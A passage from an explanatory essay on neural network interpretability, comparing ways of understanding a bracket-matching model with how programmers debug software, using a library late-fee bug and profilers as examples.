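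One commenter on the post asked what full understanding would mean. If one person had to be able to answer any question about a model, they would need all the knowledge stored in the model. If they could spend as long as they needed on a single question, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model made their answer wrong. If a good but uncertain answer were enough, the ambitious aim would hardly differ from the pragmatic one. The commenter was once more hopeful about such uncertain answers, but now thinks that even these are hard to get because networks compensate for missing parts.

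The commenter's second case is the hardest to answer because it means ruling something out. In software, an interface or a compiler's memory rules can sometimes guarantee that the rest of a program won't interfere, but researchers have no comparable guarantee for a large network. Size isn't the only obstacle, judging by the title of a January 2026 post, *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*.

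Someone who only wants to use the bracket model may not need to know how it works. They could measure how often it fails at each list length and avoid the lengths where it fails often, or check the brackets with an ordinary program. They might also find the pattern of activity that goes with nested lists and strengthen it when a list gets long. But they would have no reason from these measurements to suspect the mistake the model makes when a comment contains an unmatched bracket, which Gao and colleagues predicted from the averaging.

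### What software engineers already do

Programmers use all of these approaches too. Suppose a borrower complains that the library charged 3 pounds for a damaged cover instead of 2. With a debugger, a programmer can see that late_fee received a delay of 10 days and multiplied it by 0.30. The version history shows that somebody reused the function for damaged covers to save time. The library's instructions for the latest change mention a higher daily rate but not covers, so the new charge was an accident. A graph of all charges would show that the charge for every damaged cover rose on the same day, which is enough to arrange refunds without reading any code.

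Programmers also use profilers, which measure how long each part of a program takes to run. Like the general measurements Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, a profiler can show where a problem is before anyone understands the cause.

So these approaches do not differ in kind from the ones engineers use on software. Kästner and Crook's contrast between organisms and artefacts is less sharp than it sounds, because engineers who read a program from its binary also have to find the parts and work out what each one does. The main difference is that source code comes already divided into named functions, while researchers studying a network have to guess even whether to look at units, circuits or wider patterns, and then test that guess.

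A network's history also explains less about individual changes than a program's does, because every training step has the same purpose, to reduce the error, whereas a programmer usually has a particular reason for a change. But a network's history is easier to experiment on. Researchers can train a network again with one thing changed, as they did when they prevented the cat units from forming, while a company can't repeat ten years of programming to find out whether it needed late_fee.

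Learning mechanics comes closest to a kind of explanation that software doesn't have. Its laws are possible because one formula determines every change to a network during training, whereas people change programs for many different reasons. But this form of explanation is already familiar from physics and evolutionary biology. It also explains how networks in general come to be as they are, so someone who wants to know why a particular model closes a 40-token list with the wrong number of brackets still has to find the part of the model that averages.
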